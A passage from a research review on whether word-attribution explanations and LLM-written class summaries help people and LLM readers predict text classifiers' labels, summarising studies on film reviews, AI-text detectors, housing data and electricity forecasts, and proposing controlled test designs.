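|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Film-review sentences and income records | 32 students | New inputs, or altered versions of explained ones |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Answers by people and by ChatGPT | 36 students | New texts, paired with similar explained ones |
| Böck and colleagues | YouTube comments | Number not stated | The explained comments themselves |
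| Jalali and colleagues | Housing records | 46 people with data science experience | New records |

Only Böck and colleagues showed people the explanation of the item itself.

### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal compared LIME and Anchors with three other methods. One shows a similar known example (a prototype), another shows a series of edits that changes the label, and the third combines the other four. The table gives each method's simulation gain in points with the 95% margin of error, pooled across the forward and counterfactual tests.

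| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME clearly helped with income records (p = 0.014), but nothing clearly helped with film reviews. One likely reason is that every income record has the same few features. A participant who learns how the classifier treats education can apply that to the next record, whereas a word highlighted in one review may never appear in another. The study doesn't show that highlights are useless for text, though, because LIME's true effect on film reviews could be anywhere from a loss of nearly nine points to a gain of more than ten.

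Two items from the counterfactual test show when word scores are useful. The classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made some smaller changes. LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a score of −0.23. Because the altered version kept the positive words and replaced the negative one with a close substitute, a reader could correctly infer from the scores that the label would stay the same. Five of six responses from people with LIME or prototype explanations were right, up from three of six without explanations.

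The other item began as "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The altered version replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the label changed from positive to negative. LIME's list included all three of the original words, but each scored below 0.04 in absolute value, against a starting value of 0.91. A reader who trusted these numbers would have expected the label to stay the same. The scores also gave no information about "devoid", which was not in the original sentence. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

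Participants nonetheless rated LIME highest for both kinds of data, at 4.8 out of 7 for film reviews and 5.4 for income records.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Schoenegger and colleagues used the same kind of before-and-after test but made it easier. They picked pairs of texts with similar explanations, explained one text from each pair, and had people predict the detector's label for the other, so a word that mattered in the explained text was more likely than usual to matter in the other. Each participant saw explanations from one method for one detector.

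| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Will help me predict" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.3 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.5 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.8 |

SHAP did best, but its 2.3-point gain in readers' accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). The accuracies are consistent with 216 answers per method, which would mean that readers got just five more answers right after seeing SHAP's explanations. With LIME, accuracy fell by 9.7 points, which the researchers report as a 13% relative fall. It fell for all three detectors, even though readers rated LIME highest.

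Practice could have affected the second round, as in Hase and Bansal's two-round design, but that would not explain why people who saw LIME's explanations did so much worse than those who saw SHAP's. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest length may have contributed, because LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP coloured the whole text. A short list is easier to read and may seem clearer. LIME's scores also did no better than random scores in the test with shuffled sentences, so people may have learned cues that the detectors didn't use.

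The researchers advise against showing these explanations to untrained users in their current form, but still see value in SHAP for specialists who want to examine a detector or its data. The evidence supports this narrower case for word-level attribution better than the usual one. A misleading highlight does less harm when the reader is a specialist, who can look at many texts, rerun the scores and test a suspicion on new inputs.

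### Explaining the item to predict

The study with the largest gain also has the weakest design. Böck and colleagues showed people five YouTube comments and asked them to guess the classifier's label for each, first without an explanation and then with explanations from three methods. Accuracy was at least 12.9% higher with explanations, and integrated gradients did slightly better than LIME and GlobEnc. Böck and colleagues conclude that explanations strongly help users predict the model's output.

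The colours may instead have revealed the answers, a problem that Hase and Bansal avoid by keeping test items separate from explained ones. People also saw the same five comments in every condition, always without explanations first, so they had had more time to think about the comments by the later conditions.

The items were also unbalanced, because the classifier had labelled all five comments correctly, although it is right only 73% of the time on the full test set. People could therefore score well just by recognising counter speech. In practice, a user who sees highlights normally sees the label too, so they don't need to guess it.

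Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. They were most confident without an explanation (3.6 out of 5) and least confident with integrated gradients (2.7). In a separate task, they rated LIME the most understandable and helpful.

### LIME and SHAP on housing records

Jalali and colleagues worked with a classifier that sorts homes into three price classes. In a trial run, participants interpreted features such as the crime rate using their own ideas about housing, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Researchers can't rename highlighted words in this way, and readers already have a view about how "terrible" affects the classification of a film review.

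Participants studied three records with explanations, one from each class, and then predicted the classifier's label for two records it had got wrong. They were right in 20 of 48 cases with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP, not a significant difference. With three classes, guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants given SHAP explanations often worked out the true price class but not the wrong label the classifier had given.

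The researchers then added explanations of misclassified records and of contrasting records. For the same two test records, correct answers rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP. Some of this improvement could come from answering the same questions again, but the result suggests that the choice of examples matters, perhaps more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. People would probably learn more about the invented classifier from sixteen highlighted film reviews if several were short complaints that it had labelled positive.

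About three quarters of participants felt that the first set of explanations did not give them enough information for a new record. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether either method helped. LIME caused confusion by giving different ranges for the same feature in records with the same label, such as 0.26 to 0.36 in one and below 0.26 in another. SHAP caused confusion because its charts changed scale from record to record, so a small contribution could have a long bar. Highlights can mislead in the same way if the strongest colour always goes to the highest-scoring word, however small its score.

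### Satisfying and practical explanations

Cesarini and colleagues report that people find global explanations of text classifiers more satisfying and trustworthy, but less practical, than local ones. One global explanation consisted of word weights from a logistic regression model trained to imitate the classifier, and the other of if-then rules from a decision tree trained in the same way. The local explanations, each of a single review, came from LIME and Anchors. Neither global explanation was a prose summary, so the study is not direct evidence on class summaries.

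The 42 participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and 39 of them gave a valid answer when asked which explanation they trusted most.

| Explanation | Scope | Satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | All reviews | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree rules | All reviews | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Reviews that fit the rule | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | One review | 2.55 | 2 |

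Cesarini and colleagues think people preferred the global explanations because their words fit common sense. Anchors and LIME often picked rarer words that seemed unnatural. This reason concerns plausibility, and it could even count in favour of word-level attribution, since a developer may need to see the odd words.

"Practical" refers to speed. Participants read a review, with or without an explanation, and decided whether it was positive or negative, rather than predicting the classifier's label. Rules shortened response times more than word scores did, local explanations more than global ones, and Anchors most of all. The researchers do not report how many answers were right, so some of the time saved may come from people following the explanation without reading the review properly. The result may matter for someone who sorts reviews with a classifier's help, but it doesn't show which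 explanation teaches people how the classifier behaves.

The study shows that word scores don't have to be local. The logistic regression model gave the same label as the original classifier on 99% of reviews, while the decision tree did so on 76% with the full vocabulary. For a linear classifier like this one, a list of weighted words describes the whole model almost perfectly, without an LLM. In the study by Arora and colleagues, word lists of this kind helped people fool a classifier.

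### Words and sentences

The remaining objection is that a single word means little without its context. Hong and Roth tested this on question answering instead of classification, with an LLM instead of people reading the explanations. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

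For some explanations, an attribution method ranked parts of the passage by their influence on the answer, and a fixed template put the top-ranked part into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". For another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top-ranked evidence in more fluent prose and had instructions to add nothing. The answering models also explained themselves, either after the answer or by reasoning step by step before it. Averaged over the three models, the gains in exactly correct predictions were:

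| Explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence, with its top words | +8.6 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten by an LLM | +2.1 |
| Model's own explanation after the answer | +3.5 |
| Model's own reasoning before the answer | +21.5 |

Whole sentences helped far more than single words, and adding words to the sentence made the explanation less useful. GPT-5-mini could read the full passage in every condition, so the sentence gave it no new facts about the subject. Showing the top three sentences instead of one raised the gain to 16.9 points.

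This supports the objection to scoring single words, but not an objection to attribution in general. LIME and SHAP can score whole sentences by removing a sentence at a time. In a long film review, this would keep "rather" and "dull" together. It would not help with the review "A rather dull film.", which is only one sentence long.

The poor result for fluent rewriting is the closest test in these studies of whether a writer obscures useful evidence by making it read smoothly. GPT-4o-mini rewrote evidence that the attribution method had selected, and its version was still of little help. Hong and Roth conclude that content matters more than fluency. But GPT-4o-mini condensed one explanation at a time, so an LLM that compares hundreds of texts to write a class summary might lose more or less of the useful evidence.

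DeepSeek-R1, a second LLM reader, produced a similar ranking when it predicted one of the three models. Rewritten evidence added 0.6 points, and sentences were again the best form of attribution. Hong and Roth also trained small language models to imitate the answers, with or without explanations in the training material. Except for step-by-step reasoning, the explanations that helped GPT-5-mini most did not reliably help these trained models.

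Even a large gain in correct predictions may reflect little insight into the model being predicted. GPT-5-mini also made better predictions when it read a different model's step-by-step reasoning. Reading Llama 3's reasoning raised correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the questions. Influential sentences may help partly for the same reason, since they direct the reader to the parts of a passage that any competent model would use.

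## Whether a summary describes the classifier or only the meaning of its labels

An LLM given only the label names "positive" and "negative" can write convincing class summaries, for example, that positive reviews praise the acting or the story and negative reviews complain about the plot or the pacing. It needs no information about the classifier because it has learned from its training text what people mean by a positive review. If the classifier is usually right, these summaries will also be mostly correct. A reader can't tell them from summaries an LLM based on the classifier's behaviour.

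### What a definition of the labels can score

Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on 90% of ordinary inputs. Someone who reads only a definition of the labels, and applies it perfectly, will always predict the true label, so they match the classifier on every input it gets right and on none of its errors. In general, the share of a reader's predictions that match the classifier is

$$A=p\,c+(1-p)\,e$$

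where $p$ is the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly, $c$ is how often the reader matches it on those items, and $e$ is how often the reader matches it on its errors. Ordinary inputs have $p=0.9$ and a balanced test has $p=0.5$. The table works this out for four invented readers.

| Reader | Match on correct labels | Match on errors | Ordinary inputs | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
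| Always gives the true label | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Gives the true label nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Gives the true label but foresees 30% of errors | 100% | 30% | 93% | 65% |
| Foresees 30% of errors but misjudges some other inputs | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |

The third reader has learned a lot about the classifier, yet scores only three points higher on ordinary inputs than someone who has learned nothing about it. A study would need about 1,350 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. On the balanced test the difference is 15 points, and about 170 answers in each condition would be enough. Ordinary inputs also easily hide what the fourth reader has learned, because each point lost on the inputs the classifier labels correctly cancels nine points gained on the inputs it gets wrong.

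A balanced test doesn't solve the problem completely. The second reader scores 50% only because their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. But people and classifiers may both struggle with sarcastic or mixed reviews. If readers misjudge 5% of the reviews that the classifier gets right and 40% of those that it gets wrong, they score 67.5% on a balanced test without knowing anything about the classifier.

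Sometimes the user doesn't know what a label means. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, consider undocumented classifiers that return only a label. Their method has an LLM write varied sentences, keeps those that the classifier gives a particular label, and searches for a set that is reliable and diverse. On average, the classifiers gave about 92% of the resulting sentences the expected label. For such a classifier, even a plain definition of each label would greatly improve a user's predictions. But the method favours sentences that keep their label when the wording changes, so it would probably find the typical meaning of a label and miss unusual cases near the boundary.

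### Edits to film reviews

The best evidence that LLMs substitute the ordinary meaning of a label for the classifier's behaviour comes from counterfactual explanations, which are lightly edited versions of an input that get a different label. In *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025), three LLMs edited film reviews to change the label given by a classifier that was 89% accurate. They only had to turn complaints into praise or praise into complaints. With one worked example and no information about the classifier, Llama-2 succeeded on 78% of reviews, Llama-3.1 on 93% and GPT-4o-mini on 94%.

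Nguyen and colleagues then gave the LLMs a list of the words that mattered most to the classifier, according to a gradient-based attribution method. They also had the LLMs generate five edits of each review, ran the classifier on each edit, and kept the smallest one that changed the label. With both kinds of help, the LLMs succeeded on 97% to 100% of reviews.

To test whether these edits reflected the classifier, the researchers trained another classifier on reviews with the labels swapped. It was right on only 17% of normal test reviews, since it mostly labelled praise negative and complaints positive. To change its label from "negative" to "positive", an LLM usually has to make the review harsher. The prompts told the LLMs to adapt to the reversed labels. The table shows how often they succeeded and, in brackets, the reported change in points from their success rate with an accurate classifier.

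| LLM | List of important words | Best of several edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 16% (−81) | 44% (−53) | 38% (−60) |
| Llama-3.1 | 28% (−70) | 76% (−23) | 46% (−54) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% (−61) | 79% (−20) | 54% (−45) |

Even the 79% overstates how often a single edit succeeds, because the classifier picked the winning edit from five attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 27% success rate per attempt would be enough to produce it. The true rate for single edits could be higher if some reviews were much easier than others, but it is probably far below the 94% that GPT-4o-mini achieved unaided on the accurate classifier.

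The list of important words helped surprisingly little. With only the list, GPT-4o-mini changed about half of the important words but succeeded half as often as it did with only the best-of-several method, when it changed a fifth of them. It seems to have edited the right words in the wrong direction, much as the LLMs in Lungu and Trăușan-Matu's experiment made up directions for the words Anchors listed.

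Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the LLMs relied more on knowledge from their training than on the classifier's reasoning. The three LLMs are small and no longer current, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about newer ones. Writing a class summary also differs from editing a review. It is easier in one way, because the LLM usually sees many labelled inputs, which could correct a wrong assumption. But nearly every output of the reversed classifier contradicts the ordinary meaning of its labels, whereas the invented film classifier does so only on short, mild complaints, which an LLM could more easily dismiss as noise.

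### Features named only by letters

LLMs can learn something about a classifier even when the names of its features carry no meaning. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain classifiers of tabular data, with each feature labeled only by a letter. Each prompt contained 16 slightly altered versions of a record, showed how the classifier's output changed, and asked which features mattered most. Some of the classifiers were logistic regressions, so the researchers could compare GPT-4's answers with the classifier's weights.

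With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 chose top features that overlapped with the true ones by 0.88 on blood donor data and 0.76 on reoffending data, where 1 is perfect. Random choices scored 0.50 and 0.31. GPT-4 must have inferred this from the inputs and outputs, since the letters used as feature names had nothing to do with blood donation or crime. LIME, an ordinary attribution method, still did better, scoring 1.00 on both datasets.

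LLMs also have biases that remain when the names are removed. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 identified the right top feature on the reoffending data in about 1% of cases, compared with 13% for random choices. Kroeger and colleagues found that it listed features of similar importance in alphabetical order. GPT-4's answers also became less accurate when the prompt included many more than 16 altered records, while LIME's improved with more records. Adding more labelled examples therefore may not stop an LLM from relying on its assumptions, though newer LLMs may cope better with long prompts.

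Kroeger and colleagues also tested sentiment classifiers. They showed GPT-4 a sentence, several sets of words removed from it, and the effect of each removal on the classifier's output. For "It looked like a wonderful story.", GPT-4 picked "it", "looked" and "like" as the most important words. Someone working from the meaning of "positive" would have picked "wonderful", so GPT-4 apparently based its answer on the outputs, whether or not the answer was right.

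In 100 test sentences from each dataset, the researchers removed the words each method ranked highest and measured the change in the classifier's probability. Larger numbers are better, and the ranges cover two prompts for GPT-4 and six gradient-based methods.

| Source of the ranking | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Gradient-based methods | 0.17–0.30 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.22–0.33 |
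| GPT-4 | 0.30–0.35 | 0.32–0.33 | 0.39–0.41 |
| LIME with 16 altered copies | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 beat random choices in all six results, but by more than two standard errors in only one, if the errors are independent. It could also read the words, so part of its success may come from recognizing sentiment. Asking GPT-4 for the three most important words with the outputs hidden would show how much.

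### Stating a rule that the label doesn't reveal

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used labels with no useful meaning. Each input was a string of five words or digits, and the label was "True" or "False" according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The LLM was the classifier. It saw 64 labelled strings and labelled a new one, and in a separate task it stated the rule.

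To check that an LLM was really following the rule, the researchers also tested it on near misses, such as "parisian" when the rule required "paris". The table gives each model's average accuracy over the three types of rule it classified best.

| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label ordinary strings | 99% | 100% |
| Label the altered strings | 90% | 93% |
| Pick the rule from two options | 45% | 100% |
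| State the rule freely | 7% | 72% |

GPT-3 could label strings almost perfectly but could not state the rule, or even choose it from two options more often than chance. Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further until it followed ten types of rule with over 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings. It stated none of the rules correctly. After more training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten types.

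Sherburn and colleagues call success on this test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful self-explanation, because GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from the labelled strings in its prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about later research in which models learn to describe their own internal states. A model explains its own internal states better than other models do, but the paper attributes this to architecture rather than introspection, because the states are already in the model's own format and another model would first have to translate them.

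This doubt matters less for class summaries, because an LLM that describes a separate classifier has to work from labelled examples anyway. The 72% is therefore a rough measure of how well GPT-4 could do that in 2023, when the researchers did most of the work. The sharp rise from GPT-3 suggests that later models would do better. But the rules were much simpler than anything a film-review classifier learns, and their labels had no familiar meaning that the LLM could describe instead. An LLM can pass this test and still, when it sees the label "positive", describe ordinary praise rather than what the classifier learned.

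### What inaccurate explanations cost readers

A definition of the labels is an inaccurate explanation of any classifier that makes mistakes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 people on whether such inaccuracy harms readers. Participants predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a curve. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and highlights showed where to look.

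The researchers shifted the highlights so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the correct stretch, and each participant saw only one level. Participants first practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The test curves also had highlights, but these didn't reveal the answer because they looked the same for peaks and valleys.

| Highlighted area in the right place | Labels predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
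|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With 70% of the highlighted area in the right place, people did little better than guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive because the true difference could be anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. With perfect highlights, one cluster of participants predicted most labels correctly, but another stayed near chance. Of the 23 people shown perfect highlights who got at least 80% right, only 12 could name the pattern. People's sense of understanding fell more slowly than their accuracy. In the least well-informed group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the best-informed group.

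Little of this applies directly to prose summaries. The curves were artificial so that participants could not use prior knowledge, whereas a reader with a poor summary of a film-review classifier can fall back on the meaning of "positive" and still predict most ordinary labels. Baer and colleagues introduced errors by moving every highlight by the same proportion, whereas a label definition is wrong in every case where the classifier errs, and only in those cases. A fidelity score of 0.85 is also not equivalent to an 85% overlap. The finding most likely to hold for class summaries is that an accurate explanation may still fail to help, because readers have to work out how to use it.

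The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a correct explanation matched both the AI and the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two separately in future studies. In one condition, explanations would match the task but not the AI, as when someone reads a label definition instead of a true class summary.

### Telling the two apart

A researcher can plant a cue in the classifier that nobody would guess from its labels. For film reviews, it could work like this:

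1. Add the phrase "seen on a Tuesday" to most of the positive training reviews and to none of the negative ones, then train the classifier.
2. Add the phrase to new negative reviews and count how many become positive, to confirm that the classifier uses it.
3. Take a fresh pool of reviews and add the phrase to half of the favourable and half of the unfavourable ones.
4. Have an LLM write class summaries from the classifier's labels for this pool, and check whether they mention the phrase.
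5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a classifier trained on the original reviews.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the phrase appeared only in favourable reviews, the LLM could find it by comparing the two piles even if the classifier ignored it. When the phrase is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, it can be more common in the positive pile only if the classifier responds to it. Researchers should also plant subtler cues, such as a phrase that affects the classifier's output only in short reviews, because a fixed phrase is easier to notice than a pattern of short, mild complaints.

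Permuting the labels takes less work. If the researcher swaps the names of the two piles, the summary for "positive" should describe complaints. Calling the piles A and B removes the hint, but an LLM can still recognise that one contains mostly praise and describe praise in general. Researchers can also assign reviews to the piles at random, so that the piles don't differ systematically. The share of runs that still produce a confident summary shows how often the LLM invents a difference.

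The most direct way to tell whether a summary only defines the labels is to score readers separately on the classifier's errors, because a reader who applies a label definition perfectly will never match the classifier there. But some apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset. If half of the apparent errors of a 90% accurate classifier were mislabelled reviews, the same reader would match the classifier on that half, and would score 75% on a test with equal numbers of correct predictions and apparent errors. Someone therefore has to recheck the errors by hand before the test.

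A study with human readers would benefit most from adding a control text that only defines the labels. The LLM that writes the class summaries would also write this text, at the same length and in the same style, but from the label names alone. One group would read the definitions, another would read the summaries, and both would see the same labelled examples. The difference in their accuracy would show what the summaries add about the classifier. The comparison would also control for readers whose mistakes happen to coincide with the classifier's, because both groups find the same reviews difficult. In the study by Gajcin and colleagues, a group given only a definition of "harmful" would have shown how much the rules contributed.

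*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines methods in which one LLM describes another's internal activity in words, to find out what knowledge the second model contains. It compares two of these methods with a control that was given only the original text, using six sets of questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method and the control both answered 64% correctly. With Ministral, another LLM, the control scored 68% and the better method 61%. High scores on these questions therefore didn't require access to the internal activity. When the describing model had knowledge that the other model lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge.

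### The same scrutiny for word scores

If a classifier's labels were swapped, LIME's colours would swap too, because LIME works from the outputs. This protects word-level attribution from the fault that Nguyen and colleagues found in LLM-written edits, but its scores can be uninformative for other reasons. Kroeger and colleagues tested six gradient-based methods, and all six were worse than random choices at finding the words that mattered on IMDb. Five were worse than random on Amazon reviews, and two were on Yelp. LIME beat random choices on all three datasets. The gradient-based methods may have done badly because they score each of the many numbers that represent a word, and the researchers added up those scores, so positive and negative scores may have cancelled out.

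Even accurate scores can mislead users who misunderstand what they measure. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by how far the feature is from its average value, so a heavily weighted feature with an average value correctly gets a score near zero. This is why, for the logistic regressions, SHAP's top feature was the one with the largest weight in only 2% of cases on income data and 27% on credit data, while LIME's was in at least 99%. Another method that multiplies by the feature's value had the same percentages as SHAP. SHAP's scores describe individual records, and a user who read them as a guide to what the classifier generally relies on would often be wrong.

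Readers can also interpret highlights using what they already know about the label's meaning. Someone who sees "wonderful" in green has learned only what they would have assumed. A fair control would colour words according to a sentiment dictionary or the scores of a different classifier trained for the same task. If readers predicted the classifier's output just as well with those colours, they would have learned from the original highlights how people write reviews, but little about this classifier.

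## Whether ratings and simulated readers show what people can predict

Tests with human readers are slow. In *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), ten people spent 40 hours each predicting a language model's answers to 1,848 prompts. Many researchers therefore ask people to rate how clear or helpful an explanation is, or have an LLM do the predicting. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with an LLM reader for about seven dollars. But these measures are useful only if they favour the explanations that help people. Ratings often don't, and an LLM reader can score well without using the explanation.

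### Rating highlights that an LLM has put into words

Highlights might be easier to use if they were written out as sentences. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tested this on two classifiers, one that labels film reviews positive or negative and one that sorts news articles into four topics. They scored the words with integrated gradients and presented the scores as a heatmap of coloured words, as a fixed template filled in with the most important words and phrases, and as a short explanation written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 received the text with a score in brackets after each word. For film reviews, they also included excerpts that a separate model had picked out.

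Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read each text with one of these explanations and predicted the classifier's label. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how helpful the explanation was for guessing the label and how easy it was to understand.

| Explanation | Film reviews: correct | Helpful | Easy | News: correct | Helpful | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
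| Excerpts | 85.9% | 4.19 | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 text | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

On film reviews, people rated GPT-3.5's texts highest and also predicted best with them. On news articles, the texts again had the highest ratings but the lowest accuracy. Their accuracy was only about one standard error below that of the heatmaps, so they may not really have been worse. But people rated them as more helpful for guessing the label when they were not, which is a more direct failure than a high clarity score would be because the rating was about prediction itself.

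When people predicted the wrong topic for a news article, they rated the helpfulness of GPT-3.5's text 4.40 on average, compared with 5.63 overall. Helpfulness ratings for heatmaps were also lower in these cases, so people had some sense of when an explanation had not helped them. Ratings for ease of understanding were less sensitive to wrong predictions. GPT-3.5's text still averaged 5.10 when people got the topic wrong, slightly above the average for all heatmaps.

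A text can also be easy to read and wrong. GPT-3.5's texts about film reviews had the highest rating for ease, but Feldhus and colleagues found that they interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of cases, often because they treated a negative score as negative sentiment. The texts about news had no such mistakes. One text about a film changed "good premise" to "bad premise". A reader who sees only the prose cannot tell when a score has the wrong sign.

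The accuracies should be interpreted cautiously because people saw an explanation of the same text whose label they had to predict. The researchers deleted the label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's texts, but a remark that certain words express positive emotions still reveals the label. The study also had no condition without an explanation. It therefore shows that ratings and predictions can diverge, but not how much people learned about the classifiers. Schoenegger and colleagues avoided revealing the labels by testing people on new texts, and their participants also gave the highest ratings to LIME, the method that made their predictions worse.

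### Confidence in an electricity forecast

Fluent prose might also make readers more certain without making them more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect using forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The forecasting model predicts a number, so it isn't a classifier. Its inputs are consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. SHAP scored the inputs to each forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the scores into narratives of up to 200 words. In earlier research, narratives by these two LLMs scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality.

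The same two LLMs then acted as the readers in all five experiments, and no people took part. The readers always had the SHAP scores, so each comparison measures what the narrative adds to those scores. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reader's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
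| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict the effect of changing three inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error for a new week after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise forecasts from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise forecasts from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

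None of the accuracy differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that good narratives were not useful, but the experiments were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Three of the four differences favour the narratives. When three inputs changed, the narrative could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.79 to 2.37. The results are also noisy. In the first two rows, readers did the same task with the same kinds of information, but their accuracy with narratives was 39.2% in one experiment and 47.9% in the other, a gap nearly twice as large as the largest effect of a narrative in these four rows.

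The evidence on confidence is also weaker than the paper's summary of it. In the first experiment, most of the increase came from the SHAP scores and general accuracy figures, which together raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. The narrative added only 0.11, which was not significant (p = 0.62). In the placebo experiment, where some readers received a narrative written for a different week, real narratives did raise confidence significantly (p = 0.002). Confidence averaged 3.90 among readers given the placebo, and Lukassen and colleagues infer that text raises confidence whatever its content. But the placebo's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between real and placebo narratives (p = 0.12) doesn't show that their effects are the same.

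The result for corrupted inputs is much clearer. The researchers changed the past consumption figures so that they were far too low for cold weeks or far too high for warm ones. The readers called 30% of the resulting forecasts unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. This is partly because narratives made the readers more likely to call any forecast reliable, which also explains the slight improvement on normal inputs. The loss on corrupted inputs was bigger than that improvement, so average accuracy over the two kinds of input fell from 62.5% to 56.7%. The narratives were faithful to the SHAP scores, but they were coherent explanations of forecasts that no longer had anything to do with the household's real consumption.

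Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people even more than it sways LLMs. That is plausible, but an LLM's confidence is a number it produces on request, and prose may not affect that number the way it affects a person's confidence. The human test of time-series rules is more relevant evidence. In that test, people's confidence on heart traces rose far more than their accuracy.

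### An LLM in the reader's place

ConSim uses LLM readers to compare methods that explain a text classifier through concepts. A concept here is a weighted combination of the numbers inside the classifier. An algorithm finds the concepts, and the system usually describes each by the five words that activate it most strongly. For a classifier that assigns biographies to professions, one concept might be "surgery, operation, procedure, anaesthesia, scalpel". A list of the concepts that matter most for the label "surgeon" is a class-level explanation, like a class summary, but made of separate words instead of sentences.

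A full test runs as follows:

1. The LLM reader receives a description of the task and the names of the classes. In some conditions it also receives the important concepts for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's labels. In some conditions, each text comes with the concepts that influenced its label.
3. It predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, with no explanations of them.
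4. The researchers count how many predictions match the classifier and compare the result with the score for the same prompt without explanations.

Half of the texts are ones the classifier mislabels, as in a balanced test with people. Some conditions skip the second step to test the class-level concepts alone.

When GPT-4o-mini was the reader and the prompt contained the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself without using the concepts, which it can do when the text is, for example, a surgeon's biography.

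They therefore ran the experiments again with anonymous class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". The reader could still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it had to work out which class surgeons belonged to. Explanations clearly helped here, but adding concepts for individual texts to the class-level concepts brought no further improvement. This seems to support global explanations over local ones, though later experiments cast doubt on what the gain measures.

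Two versions of Gemini 1.5 ranked the methods much as GPT-4o-mini did, so the ranking doesn't depend on one LLM. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

### Small gains with real class names

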